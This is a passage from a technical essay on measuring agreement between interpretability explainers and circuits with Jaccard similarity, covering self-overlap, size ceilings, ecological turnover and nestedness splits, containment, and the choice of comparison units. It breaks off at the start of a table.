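Mendoza-Smith then trained two standard autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. By the same definition, 68% of the features in one were novel relative to the other, which makes a novelty rate of 85% less striking. A less compressed version of the new autoencoder also had a rate of 68%, so it differed from the standard autoencoder no more than a second standard one did.

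### How well explainers agree with themselves

Many explainers would return a different set if run again, because they rely on random sampling or on the researcher's choice of prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) measures this variation by running SHAP five times on the same input and comparing the runs, using J on the top k features as one of its measures.

Overlap also depends on the data sample. *MCIR* (2026) reports a self-overlap for SHAP's top 30 features of 0.64 with subsamples of 20% of the data and 0.75 with subsamples of 60%. With the 20% subsamples, a J of 0.65 between SHAP and another explainer would be about as high as SHAP's agreement with itself.

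Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured self-overlap for circuits in much more detail. They applied methods from the EAP family to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks, which were naming the person who receives something, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a date with a later year than the one in the prompt. They made 100 new datasets by bootstrapping (drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement) and found a circuit for each.

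The average J between these circuits was 0.56. It ranged from 0.33, for the instruction-tuned Llama on the date task, to 1.00, for GPT-2 small on verbs. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average J of 0.80. But the researchers didn't paraphrase the verb task, on which bootstrapped circuits were the most stable. For the five combinations of model and task with both results, the gap is wider, with averages of 0.43 for bootstrapping and 0.80 for paraphrasing.

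The instability starts with the scores of individual edges. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they used EAP's approximation instead, it often exceeded the average. A circuit method averages these noisy scores and applies a cut-off, so a small change in score can move an edge into or out of the circuit.

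Changing the method's settings adds further variation. For GPT-2 small on the date task, the researchers varied the resampling, the type of intervention, the estimator, the way of averaging and the pruning all at once. They compared 125 of the resulting circuits, and no method produced consistently similar ones. In a larger collection of 330 circuits, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Of these, 231 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits and 94 in at least 30%. The researchers report that seven edges appeared in over 80%, but their list of frequencies shows only four. The most common edge, from a late feed-forward layer to the output, appeared in 91.5%.

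So the circuits vary a great deal, but they all come from 1.4% of the graph. Two random sets of 200 edges drawn from those 464 would have an expected J of 0.27, compared with 0.003 if they were drawn from the whole graph. But 0.27 is too strict a baseline, because explainers that agree on the important edges will leave out most of the others. A fair baseline is somewhere between the two numbers.

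Some pairs of settings gave almost unrelated circuits, although nobody had set out to find circuits that differ. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the date task, one circuit had 28 edges, another had 10, and J was 0.086, which corresponds to three shared edges. Given the difference in size, J could not have exceeded 0.36. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model on almost the same share of prompts, 19% and 20%.

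Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average J under bootstrapping is above 0.8. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on verbs passes. The threshold is also hard for small circuits to meet. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have a J of 6/8, or 0.75, and several of the circuits they found in Llama were about that size.

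### Self-overlap as a limit

Self-overlap gives a baseline for interpreting other comparisons. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and found average J values between 0.30 and 0.66. Some of Méloux and colleagues' circuits overlapped just as little, even though the task stayed the same. The two studies used different models and methods, so neither can serve as a baseline for the other, but a new study can easily measure its own self-overlap.

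*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the overlap between circuits from different samples of the same input group with the overlap between circuits from different groups. For attention heads, the average J was higher within groups in all five models, but only by 0.014 to 0.042, so the type of input made a real but small difference.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used self-overlap to argue that circuits for different tasks are similar. In one Gemma-3 model, circuits for any two rating tasks shared about half or more of their components. To judge whether that was high, the researchers split the data for a single task in two and found a circuit for each half. The overlap between these two circuits was equal to or higher than the overlap between tasks. Where the two overlaps are equal, circuits for different tasks differ no more than noise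 in the method would explain.

More generally, two explainers can't be expected to agree more than each agrees with itself. The exact limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose that explainer A selects unit i with probability pᵢ on any given run and explainer B selects it with probability qᵢ, and that all runs are independent. Two runs of A share Σpᵢ² units on average, two runs of B share Σqᵢ², and a run of A shares Σpᵢqᵢ with a run of B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

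Σpᵢqᵢ ≤ √(Σpᵢ² × Σqᵢ²).

The average number of units that A and B share is therefore at most the geometric mean of the numbers each shares with itself. For top-ten sets, if A shares nine units with itself and B shares four, A and B can share at most six on average, a J of about 0.43. If they share five, J is 0.33, which seems poor but is close to the limit. An explainer can also agree better with a more stable explainer than with itself. In this example, B shares four units with itself but could share up to six with A on average.

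The calculation fails if the runs aren't independent. If both explainers use the same sample of prompts, and that sample contains unusually many questions about dates, both may select the same irrelevant edge. Their overlap with each other can then exceed the overlap either one has with itself across samples. Researchers can avoid this by drawing a separate sample for each explainer.

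## Comparing explanations of different sizes

Explainers often select different numbers of units. For the film review that Camburu and colleagues used, the minimal sufficient subset contains "very" and "good", while the Shapley values also give weight to "nice". J is 2/3, although the larger explanation contains every word of the smaller one. This is the highest J possible between a two-word and a three-word explanation, because J cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger.

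Let A be the smaller set, B the larger, and m the number of units they share, so that J = m / (|A| + |B| − m). Every extra shared unit raises the top of this fraction and lowers the bottom, so J is highest when m is as large as possible. The sets can't share more units than A contains. When m = |A|, the bottom of the fraction is |B|, and therefore

J ≤ |A| / |B|.

Suppose one explainer selects five words of a 200-word text and another selects fifty, including all five. Their Jaccard similarity is 5/50, or 0.10, the highest possible for selections of these sizes. Two explainers that select eleven words each and share two also get 0.10, because they select twenty different words in total. Yet each of these leaves out nine of the other's words, while the fifty-word explanation contains the whole five-word one.

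The ceiling matters even when the sizes are much closer. If a 100-edge circuit contains every edge of a 70-edge circuit, their Jaccard similarity is still only 0.7, below Méloux and colleagues' stability threshold of 0.8.

Large differences in sparsity occur in practice. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, ran six explainers on four neural networks that detect malware or software vulnerabilities, and found some of the explainers couldn't produce sparse explanations. They count this as a serious fault, because a security analyst can't investigate a large set of features at once.

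### Subsets and replacements

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they compare lists of species. Two sites can have a low J because one has only some of the other's species, or because each has species of its own. Andrés Baselga separated these causes by splitting the Jaccard dissimilarity, 1 − J, into turnover, the part due to some species replacing others, and nestedness, the part due to one list being longer.

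Loiseau, Thuiller and colleagues (2021), in *Maximizing regional biodiversity requires a mosaic of protection levels*, used this split to compare the fish, birds and alpine plants in protected areas with those in nearby unprotected areas. Turnover made up 74% of the dissimilarity on average, so each kind of area had many species that the other lacked. They had expected the unprotected areas to hold a subset of the species in the protected ones.

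For explanations, let u be the number of units only in A and v the number only in B. Because A is the smaller set, u is never larger than v, and Baselga's formulas become

1 − J = (u + v) / (m + u + v)

turnover = 2u / (m + 2u)

nestedness = (v − u) / (m + u + v) × m / (m + 2u).

Turnover and nestedness add up to 1 − J. Turnover is the dissimilarity that would remain if B had only u units of its own instead of v. *Quantifying Phylogenetic Beta Diversity* (Leprieur, Albouy and colleagues, 2012) describes it as the proportion of species that would be replaced if both communities had the same number of species.

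For the explanations of five and fifty words, m is 5, u is 0 and v is 45. Turnover is 0 and nestedness is 0.90, so all the dissimilarity comes from the difference in size. For the two eleven-word explanations, m is 2, and u and v are both 9. Turnover is 18/20, or 0.90, and nestedness is 0.

Most real pairs have some turnover and some nestedness. Méloux and colleagues' two Llama circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three, which gives a J of 0.086. Most of the dissimilarity is turnover (14/17, or 0.82), and only 0.09 is nestedness, which comes from the difference in size. If both circuits had ten edges and still shared three, J would be only about 0.18.

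Carvalho, Cardoso and Gomes (2012), in *Determining the relative roles of species replacement and species richness differences*, proposed a rival split, which divides both parts by the full union:

replacement = 2u / (m + u + v)

richness difference = (v − u) / (m + u + v).

For the Llama circuits, replacement is 0.40 and the richness difference is 0.51. The difference in size therefore accounts for most of the dissimilarity in this split, but only a small part of it in Baselga's. Da Silva, Almeida-Neto and Arena (2014) warn in *Amphibian Beta Diversity in the Brazilian Atlantic Forest* that the two approaches can give radically different results on the same dataset, although both gave similar results on their own lists of amphibians.

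The two splits measure different things. Suppose the larger Llama circuit grew to 100 edges without gaining any more of the smaller one's edges. Baselga's turnover would stay at 0.82, because v doesn't appear in its formula, while Carvalho and colleagues' replacement would fall from 0.40 to 0.13. If the explanations of five and fifty words shared no words, Baselga's turnover would be 1, but replacement would be 0.18 and the richness difference would be the other 0.82.

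Baselga's split is usually the better choice for comparing explainers, because the extra units a dense explainer selects don't mask the ones it missed. The rival split is useful for measuring the share of the union that is present only because one explainer selected more units.

### Containment and the overlap coefficient

A simpler remedy is to divide the number of shared units, m, by the size of one set instead of the size of the union. The containment of A in B is m/|A|, and the containment of B in A is m/|B|. The overlap coefficient is m divided by the size of the smaller set, so it equals the higher of the two containments. The coefficient is 1 for the five-word and fifty-word explanations, and 0.18 for the two eleven-word explanations.

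*Revealing Beta-Diversity Patterns of Breeding Bird and Lizard Communities* uses the same quantity under the name Simpson similarity. It contains the same information as Baselga's turnover, because

1 − turnover = overlap coefficient / (2 − overlap coefficient).

The same formula converts feature agreement into J. In effect, turnover is the Jaccard dissimilarity corrected for size, and the overlap coefficient is the corresponding feature agreement.

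The two containments together also determine J:

1/J = 1/(containment of A in B) + 1/(containment of B in A) − 1.

The overlap coefficient alone can be misleading when one set is too large. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave language models a table of statistical results and asked them to list the genes that met a significance standard. Under a relaxed standard, ChatGPT's list had a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 with the correct list and Gemini's had 0.28, partly because the models selected too many genes. Because the lists varied in length, Riasat also reported the overlap coefficient, which ranked the models in the same order. But a model that listed every gene in the table would get a perfect overlap coefficient, so the measure can't detect when a model selects too many genes.

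Very large sets have the same advantage when researchers compare explainers. If B covers 80% of the universe, the expected containment of a random set A in B is 0.8, because each unit of A has a 0.8 probability of being in B. If an explainer selects 160 words of the 200-word text, about 32% of random five-word explanations would lie wholly inside its set. If it selects fifty words, the expected containment is 0.25, and only about one in 1,200 would lie wholly inside. A containment of 1 is therefore strong evidence against chance if B has fifty words, but weak evidence if it has 160.

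Researchers can adjust containment for chance in the same way as J, but the adjusted score is unstable when B is very large. When B has 160 words, a five-word explanation scores 1 if all its words are in B, 0 if four are, and −1 if three are. Researchers would need to average the score over many texts before drawing strong conclusions from it.

A difference between the two containments is also easy to misread. Both divide the number of shared items, m, by the size of one set, so their ratio is always the ratio of the set sizes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits for copying rare and common words in the Pythia language models. In most of the models, the rare-word circuits contained a larger share of the common-word circuits' edges than the reverse. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, circuits for the rarest words averaged 3,976 edges and circuits for the most common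 words averaged 3,296. For circuits of these sizes, containment is 1.21 times higher in one direction, whichever edges they share. In the smallest model, the rare-word circuits were smaller than the common-word circuits, and the difference in containment was reversed. Because the difference gives no information beyond the set sizes, the useful evidence is how high the containments are.

Another possible correction divides J by its ceiling, so that a set wholly inside another always scores 1. A little algebra gives

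J / ceiling = (m / |A|) × |B| / (|B| + |A| − m).

Dividing J by its ceiling, which is |A|/|B| when B is the larger set, gives the overlap coefficient multiplied by a factor that approaches 1 as B grows. Like the overlap coefficient, this corrected score favours large sets, because a larger set contains more of the smaller set's words by chance. If a random five-word explanation shares the four words expected by chance with a 160-word one, J is 4/161, or 0.025. The ceiling is 5/160, or 0.031, so the corrected score is about 0.8. Two random five-word explanations would average about 0.01. An explainer could therefore improve its corrected score against sparse explainers just by selecting more words.

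### Giving both explainers the same k

If the top-k sets from both explainers use the same k, their Jaccard similarity can be as high as 1. Using the same k makes sense if the user will see exactly k reasons. Otherwise, it can change one of the explanations substantially.

Suppose the five-word explainer gave every other word a score of zero. With k = 50, the researcher has to add 45 of those words to its set. If the software picks them at random, about ten will also be in the fifty-word explanation, and J will rise from 0.10 to about 0.18 entirely because of words to which the five-word explainer gave no weight. Tiny nonzero scores cause much the same problem, because their order may be mostly noise.

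With k = 5, the researcher must instead drop 45 words from the dense explanation. This does little harm if five of its words have much higher scores than the rest. But if all fifty have nearly equal scores, the top five are close to a random draw, and 58% of such draws would include none of the sparse explainer's five words. J would then be 0, even though the full fifty-word explanation contained all five.

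Warnecke and colleagues give an example of such an explanation, produced by LEMNA, an explainer designed for security, for a neural network's decision about a snippet of code. The explanation was unfocused because it was not sparse enough. A top-five set taken from it could depend on very small differences between scores.

### Trying many cut-offs

A researcher can calculate J at many cut-offs and plot the results, instead of choosing one. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) did this in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* to compare two tasks that use the same language model: predicting the next word of a Harry Potter chapter and predicting the brain activity of people reading it. The same procedure works for comparing explainers.

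One study scored words with Integrated Gradients and, for each task, kept the smallest set of words that held t% of the total attribution, using 15 values of t from 1 to 98. The Jaccard similarity between the tasks' sets was about 0.1 to 0.2 for values of t up to 10, and above 0.8 at 98. A researcher who used only one of these cut-offs could have concluded either that the tasks rely on different words or that they rely on mostly the same ones.

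To interpret the curve, Proietti and colleagues drew 100 pairs of random sets for each threshold, matching the sizes of the real sets. The overlap between random sets was close to zero at the strictest thresholds and grew with t. The real sets overlapped more, though at the larger thresholds their J was at most about twice that of the random sets. For every model, the area under the real curve was significantly larger than under the random one.

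The area under the curve is a convenient summary, but most of it comes from high thresholds, where both sets contain many words and J is high for almost any pair. The area is therefore a poor measure of whether the two tasks share their most important words, and the left end of the curve is a better one.

Equal shares of attribution also don't guarantee equal set sizes. Next-word prediction needed more words than brain prediction to reach the same share in the models' early layers, but fewer in the middle and late layers. Each point on the curve therefore has its own maximum possible Jaccard similarity. Random sets of matching sizes show the similarity expected by chance, but they don't remove this limit.

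If one explainer returns a fixed set and the other returns a ranking, it can help to keep the fixed set and vary only the cut-off k on the ranking. If the sparse explainer's five words are the top five in the dense explainer's ranking, J rises to 1 at k = 5 and then falls to 0.10 at k = 50. If they are ranked 46th to 50th, J stays at 0 until k = 46 and reaches 0.10 at k = 50. J and both containments are the same in the two cases at k = 50, but the full curve shows whether the dense explainer also ranked those five words highest.

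The highest point on such a curve is the best of many attempts, so it tends to look good even for a random set. A fair baseline comes from repeating the whole procedure with random sets of five and recording the highest J for each.

### Matching on faithfulness

These remedies correct for differences in size, but a difference in size can itself be a finding. One explainer may need twice as many units as another to account for the same behaviour. To allow for this, a researcher can set a standard of faithfulness, such as keeping 80% of the model's accuracy when everything outside the selected set is ablated. The researcher then takes the smallest set that meets the standard from each explainer and compares these sets, even if their sizes differ.

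*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model had to repeat the target word next.

The researchers ran ACDC on 75 combinations of model, word frequency and data sample. For each combination, they also ranked the edges with EAP and EAP-IG and kept as many from the top of each ranking as ACDC had selected. They then tested each circuit by replacing the signals on all edges outside it with signals from a corrupted prompt, which had random words in place of the repeated ones.

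At this size, the EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15% of the original accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC's circuits kept 79–99%. The table gives the average accuracy on the task, J at equal size, and how much larger an EAP-IG circuit had to be to keep at least half of the model's accuracy.

| Pythia model | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy at ACDC's size | J, EAP and ACDC | J, EAP-IG and ACDC | Size EAP-IG needed |
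|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 42% | 24% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 1.5 times ACDC's |
| 160M | 92% | 15% | 0.38 | 0.42 | 2 times |
| 410M | 96% | 9% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 3 times |
| 1B | 93% | 6% | 0.32 | 0.36 | 3 times |
| 1.4B | 88% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 5 times |

(The 70M model is a special case, since the full model gets only about half of the prompts right.)

The sets are the same size, so J can be as high as 1. For the larger models, however, J compares a circuit that works with one that doesn't. In the 1.4B model, a J of 0.28 means that EAP-IG selected about 44% of ACDC's edges, but the EAP-IG circuit almost never gave the right answer.

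This is likely because EAP-IG scores each edge separately. Information has to travel along a complete route to reach the output, so if a route has three edges and only two are in the top k, those two may contribute nothing. ACDC tests removing each edge while the rest of the current circuit is in place. However, the comparison favours ACDC, because the researchers chose the circuit sizes based on how well ACDC's circuits performed. They also note that a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery.

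Some of the fall in J from the smallest model to the largest occurs because sparser explanations overlap less by chance. ACDC kept about 31% of the edges in the 70M model and 3% in the 1.4B model, so the J expected by chance is about 0.18 for the 70M model and 0.01 for the 1.4B model. Adjusting for chance lowers EAP-IG's J with ACDC from 0.60 to 0.51 in the 70M model and from 0.28 to 0.27 in the 1.4B model, so the two methods still agree less in the largest model.

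Much of the disagreement between ACDC and EAP-IG involves edges that ACDC itself selected inconsistently. ACDC selected edges for five groups of inputs, four with words of different frequencies and one with a mixture. In the 1.4B model, EAP-IG's equal-sized set excluded 28% of the edges that ACDC selected for all five groups and 84% of those it selected for only one group.

Requiring a more faithful EAP-IG circuit can lower J. In the 1.4B model, the EAP-IG circuit had to be five times as large as ACDC's, so J can't exceed 0.20. This larger circuit includes every edge of the equal-sized one, so it still contains at least about 44% of ACDC's edges. J must therefore be between about 0.08 and 0.20, compared with 0.28 for the equal-sized circuits. However, the share of ACDC's edges in the EAP-IG circuit can't have fallen and has probably risen. Comparisons of sets matched on faithfulness therefore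 need to report containment as well as J.

Even these circuits are not matched in accuracy. The EAP-IG circuit that is five times as large gets 60% of the prompts right, while ACDC's gets 88%. A closer match would need an even larger EAP-IG circuit or a smaller, less accurate ACDC circuit.

Matching explanations on faithfulness also depends on the type of ablation, because a circuit that meets the standard with one type may fail it with another. When the researchers replaced signals with zeros instead of with signals from corrupted prompts, the accuracy of circuits in the three largest models fell to near chance. Some explainers may never meet the standard at a useful size, and it is better to report that than to lower the standard for them alone.

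### Averages over pairs of different sizes

Averaging J over many inputs can reverse a comparison when the set sizes vary. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether explainer X or Y agrees better with SHAP. The researcher runs all three on 100 texts and lets each one select any number of words. In the made-up results below, a pair is lopsided if one set is five times as large as the other, so J can be at most 0.20.

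| Comparison | Average J, equal-sized pairs | Average J, lopsided pairs | Average J, all 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and SHAP | 0.70 (20 texts) | 0.18 (80 texts) | 0.28 |
| Y and SHAP | 0.60 (80 texts) | 0.12 (20 texts) | 0.50 |

X agrees better with SHAP than Y does on both equal-sized and lopsided pairs, but Y's overall average is much higher. Most of X's pairs are lopsided, so its average includes many scores that cannot exceed 0.20. If both kinds of pair had equal weight, X would average 0.44 and Y 0.36.

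This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a real case when it compared circuit size, as a share of the model's graph, with the share of edges that ACDC selected for all five groups of inputs. The correlation was 0.96 across all the models together but averaged 0.01 within individual models. Some models had larger circuits relative to their graphs and also more shared edges, so pooling made the two measures look closely related. The same problem affected 47 of the 80 pairs of structural and functional measures tested.

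The simplest safeguard is to group pairs of explanations by the ratio of their set sizes and compare explainers within each group. If the ranking of explainers changes between groups, a single average over all pairs can't describe that ranking.

### What to report

For each pair of explanations, researchers should report J, its ceiling, chance J, the size of each set and containment in both directions. The table gives these values for three pairs from the 200-word text. The sets in the last row share four words, which is the average for random sets of those sizes.

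| Set sizes | Shared words | J | Ceiling | Chance J | Shorter in longer | Longer in shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 50 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 11 and 11 | 2 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.030 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 5 and 160 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.800 | 0.025 |

The first two rows have the same J and similar chance levels, but their ceilings and containments differ. In the last row, J is exactly at chance, so the high containment of 0.800 is not evidence of agreement beyond chance.

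For one pair, a reader can calculate all of these numbers from the two set sizes, the number of shared units and n. This doesn't work with averages over many pairs. Suppose explainer A selects five words and B selects fifty on half of the texts, while A selects fifty and B selects five on the other half. Both average 27.5 words, so the ceiling appears to be 1, although J can't exceed 0.10 on any text. Researchers should therefore calculate the ceiling, chance J and containments for each pair before averaging them.

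## Choosing the units that are compared

Jaccard similarity counts only exact matches, so a near miss is scored as a mismatch, whether the units are neighbouring pixels, two words from one phrase or two columns that record almost the same thing.

When the units are pixels, the effect of a one-pixel shift on J depends on the shape of the explanation. Suppose two explainers each trace the edge of a cat's ear with a line one pixel wide, and the lines run side by side. Most viewers couldn't tell the pictures apart, but the lines share no pixels, so J is 0. If both explainers instead highlight a solid square of ten by ten pixels, one square a pixel to the right of the other, the squares share 90 of 110 pixels and J is 0.82.

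Comparing coarser units raises the Jaccard score of related explanations, but it also raises the score of unrelated ones, because there are fewer units to choose from.

### From words to phrases

One sentence from a restaurant review that a model has classed as negative reads, "The young waiter spilled hot soup on my sister." Explainer A selects "waiter", "spilled" and "soup", while explainer B selects "young", "spilled" and "hot". We can divide the sentence into five phrases ("the young waiter", "spilled", "hot soup", "on" and "my sister") and count a phrase as selected if it contains any selected word.

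| Unit | A selects | B selects | J | Average J if B chose three words at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | waiter, spilled, soup | young, spilled, hot | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Phrase | the young waiter, spilled, hot soup | the young waiter, spilled, hot soup | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Comparing by phrase raises the score from slightly below chance to perfect. Chance alone would rarely produce this match, since only 6 of the 84 possible sets of three words fall in exactly these three phrases. Whether the two explanations should count as identical depends on the model. If it marks reviews down for mentioning someone's youth, B reveals the problem and A doesn't, but the phrase-level score hides this difference.

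*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* tested phrases as the unit of comparison on real explanations. The researchers ran six explainers on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In an example about shipyard workers unloading ships, 12 of the 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) appear in at least one explainer's top four, but most explainers pick at least one token from "are standing" and at least one from "are unloading".

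Some of these near misses are systematic. The researchers looked at 1,963 two-word phrases such as "the ships" that four of the explainers all selected. Plain gradients picked the noun in 99% of them. In almost half of those cases, gradients multiplied by the input picked the word before the noun, such as "the".

For each pair of explainers, the study gives a token 1 point if both select it and half a point if only one does, then averages over all tokens that either selected. The resulting agreement score equals (1 + J)/2, so J is twice the score minus 1. This conversion also works for averages, unlike the one from feature agreement. The table shows the study's results and its two baselines converted to J.

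| Unit | Agreement | J | J for random sets | J for shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Phrase | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

Phrases appear clearly better than tokens when compared with random sets (J is 0.24 above the baseline for phrases and 0.14 above it for tokens), but the random sets were usually smaller than the real explanations. The random sets match the size of a top-four explanation, whereas the researchers kept every token that scored above the sentence's average and above both of its neighbours. This cut-off selected between 4.5 and 7.3 tokens on average, depending on the explainer.

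The shuffled baseline is fairer. It moves each explainer's scores to random tokens, applies the same cut-off and compares the result with the original explanation. Averaged over the six explainers, similarity exceeds this baseline by about 0.07 for tokens and 0.06 for phrases. Coarser units alone would therefore have produced nearly all of the rise from 0.22 to 0.38. For both tokens and phrases, Integrated Gradients agreed more with a shuffled copy of its own scores than with any other explainer.

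The researchers propose a stricter cut-off, the average of the positive scores only. With this cut-off, every explainer at both levels agrees with the others more than with its shuffled copy. They also warn against using phrases for every task, because in some tasks it matters a great deal whether an explainer picks a noun or its modifier.

### From pixels to regions

The difference between coarse and fine units appears largest in images. Krishna and colleagues explained the predictions of ResNet-18, an image classifier. LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that, like LIME, fits a linear model to the outputs for altered inputs) scored superpixels, which are regions treated as single units, and their feature agreement was 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored individual pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. Krishna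 and colleagues suggest that disagreement could vary significantly with the granularity of the image.

That may well be true, but these two numbers are weak evidence for it, because the methods and the measure changed along with the unit. The measure is the smaller problem, since the gap remains when both pairs are compared by rank correlation, which was 0.90 for LIME and KernelSHAP. The larger problem is that LIME and KernelSHAP work in such similar ways that they might agree closely on any unit.

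The superpixels probably raised agreement too. They came from maps that outline the objects in each photograph, and such a map may contain only a few regions. If there are four regions and each explainer selects its top three, feature agreement can't fall below 0.67.

A better test would keep the explainers fixed and change only the unit. For example, a researcher could combine the scores from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad within each superpixel, then compute the rank correlation again. The researcher would have to decide, for example, whether to let positive and negative scores cancel, and whether to use sums, which favour large regions, or averages, which favour small regions with a few high scores. The researchers who studied phrases avoided adding scores because explainers differ in which kinds of word they favour. They instead counted a phrase as selected if any of its tokens was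 selected, which makes long phrases more likely to be selected by chance.

### Correlated columns

Columns in a table have no grammar or position, so researchers usually group them by correlation. *MCIR* does this with a measure called Group-Jaccard. It replaces each selected column with the group that the column belongs to, then computes J on the groups:

Group-Jaccard = |g(A) ∩ g(B)| / |g(A) ∪ g(B)|,

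where g(A) is the set of groups with at least one column in A. If the loan grade and the interest rate belong to the same group, an explanation that names one now matches an explanation that names the other.

The paper also introduces an explainer called MCIR, which scores a column by how much information it adds about the model's output beyond the columns most closely related to it. The researchers tested it on models that forecast household electricity demand in five areas of Norway from 28 columns, such as past demand and weather. They compared MCIR's top eight columns on the full data with its top eight on samples of 200 hours. They also measured MCIR's overlap with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees.

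| Area | J, full data and sample | Group-Jaccard | J, MCIR and TreeSHAP | Group-Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO1 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| NO2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| NO3 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| NO4 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| NO5 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Grouping usually raises the score, which suggests that some of the mismatched columns were closely related. But it lowers the score for the samples in NO1 and for the comparison with TreeSHAP in NO4.

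It can do so because it merges matches as well as mismatches. Suppose two explanations of a loan decision both select interest rate, grade and past default, and one adds income while the other adds age. They share three of five columns, so J is 0.60. If the three shared columns form one group, and income and age each belong to a separate group, the explanations share one of three groups and Group-Jaccard is 0.33. In NO4, the scores correspond to five shared columns out of eleven and three shared groups out of seven, so those five columns must fall into at most three groups.

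Another table in the paper compares explanation methods on a model that recognises human activities from 561 smartphone features. MCIR and PCIR, an earlier explainer from the same line of work, had a J of 0.95 on their top 20 features. Neither had a J above 0.06 with SHAP, SAGE (another method based on Shapley values) or HSIC (a measure of statistical dependence). Two lists of 20 that share two features have a J of 0.05, and choosing both lists at random gives about 0.02 on average.

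Grouping duplicate columns doesn't remove every disagreement between explainers. Suppose two columns are exact copies, and MCIR scores each by what it adds to the other. Both score zero, so the whole group may drop out of MCIR's selected set, while SHAP may still give both copies substantial scores. The selected sets can then differ even after grouping, because MCIR and SHAP treat duplicated information differently.

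The researchers also warn that correlated columns aren't necessarily causally or functionally interchangeable. A model might use the interest rate and ignore the grade, even though the two rise and fall together. Changing the grade alone would then not change the prediction. An applicant given the grade as an explanation would have the wrong column, even if Group-Jaccard counted it as a match.

Two columns in the same group can also have a correlation below the threshold. For the Norwegian data, the researchers linked every pair of columns with a correlation of at least 0.85 in absolute value and treated each connected cluster as a group. If columns 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.85, and so do columns 2 and 3, all three are in one group, even though the correlation between columns 1 and 3 could be as low as 0.445.

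### Partial credit and one-to-one matching

Feature selection researchers met the same problem earlier, because an algorithm may choose different but nearly identical columns from different samples of data. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (Bommert and Rahnenführer, 2020) compares several measures that give credit when the chosen columns are similar.

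One variant of Jaccard similarity, from Zucknick and colleagues, adds correlations to the numerator. For every column in A, it adds up the correlations with columns found only in B, ignoring those below a threshold, and divides by the size of B. It then does the same in the other direction. For two single columns with a correlation of 0.95, the score is a sensible 0.95. But if each set has ten columns, and each column has exactly one such near-copy in the other set, the score is only 0.095, because the correlations are divided by set size.

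Bommert and Rahnenführer themselves object that Group-Jaccard doesn't correct for chance. In their example, seven features fall into groups of three, two and two similar features. If two explainers each choose three of the seven at random, J averages 0.30 and Group-Jaccard averages 0.66. Group-Jaccard's chance level depends on how the features are correlated, so there is no general formula for it. Bommert and Rahnenführer estimate it for real data by drawing 10,000 random pairs of sets.

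They also object to measures that let many columns match one. Suppose A contains ten near-copies of the interest rate and B contains only one. Group-Jaccard is 1, because both sets reduce to the same group. If each column can match only one other, there is one matched pair and nine columns in A are left unmatched, so J is 1/10, or 0.10. The higher score is reasonable for checking whether both explanations contain the same information, but the lower one is better if someone has to read, collect or audit the columns.

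Finding the best set of one-to-one matches can be slow. Bommert and Rahnenführer recommend instead counting the unmatched columns in each set that have a similar column in the other, then taking the smaller count. This gave nearly the same results as finding the best matches.

None of these measures can detect that a column is equivalent to a combination of others. For example, interest rate and credit history together determine the loan grade, but if neither correlates strongly with it, a measure could count no similarity between the grade and those two columns.

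### Nodes and edges in circuits

The natural units of a circuit are its edges and its nodes, and the choice between them can decide whether two circuits look alike. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of circuits in GPT-2 small, found with a search that penalises shared edges. Two of the circuits name the person who receives something in a sentence, and both get every prompt right. They have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.041 when the units are edges. It is 0.642 when the units are nodes.

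A node J of 0.642 is weak evidence that the circuits use mostly the same components, because circuits this large would overlap heavily by chance. One circuit includes 67.7% of the nodes and the other 73.0%. Two random selections of those sizes would share 49.4% of all nodes and cover 91.3% between them, for an expected J of 0.54. The lowest possible J for these sizes is 0.41. The node score therefore gives little support to the idea that the circuits connect mostly the same components in different ways, which is close to what Chen and colleagues suggest when they write that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components.

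The same calculation changes the picture for other tasks:

| Task | Nodes in each circuit | Node J | Chance node J | Adjusted node J | Edge J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
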